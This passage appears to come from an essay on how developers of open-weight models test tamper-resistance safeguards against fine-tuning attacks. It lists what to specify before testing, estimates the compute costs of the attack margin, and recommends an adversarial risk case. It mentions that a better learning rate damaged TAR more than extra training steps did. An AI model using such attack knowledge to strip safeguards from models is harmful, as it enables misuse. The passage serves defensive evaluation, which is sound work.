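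The developer can add layers at any point, but they should count towards passing only if they lower the measured score or the developer has separate evidence of how many attackers they stop. If a new model needs data filtering, the developer has to estimate the worst case on smaller versions before the main training run.

### What to specify before testing

The developer should write down the following before anyone runs a test:

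- the harm, the proxy tasks, the value of H and the probability of harm it would accept
- the attackers, including their money, chips, skill, documents and the number of years they have
- the budget B in chip-hours, tokens and dangerous examples, counting failed runs
- the margin m and the reason for choosing it
- the attacks, including combinations such as fine-tuning followed by supplied documents, and the outsiders who will run some of them
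- the never-trained reference, or the closest substitute if nobody has trained one
- how much general ability an attacked model must keep for the attack to count
- the result that would stop the release.

The margin can be expensive to test. Multiplying the 34 chip-hours by TAR's factor of 75 gives 2,550 chip-hours, or about $17,500. For a model of Inkling's size, the same factor gives about 360,000 chip-hours, or about $2.5 million. That is a lot for a university, but it is about 5% of the chip-hours Reflection AI used for Beam's reinforcement learning. A developer could use some of that compute to try more attack settings instead of running a longer attack, since a better learning rate did much more damage to TAR than extra steps.

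Clymer and colleagues also recommend that reviewers read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. For an open release, the people writing the risk case should have the weights and the full budget of m·B. Otherwise, they can criticise the developer's attack but can't try to develop a stronger one.
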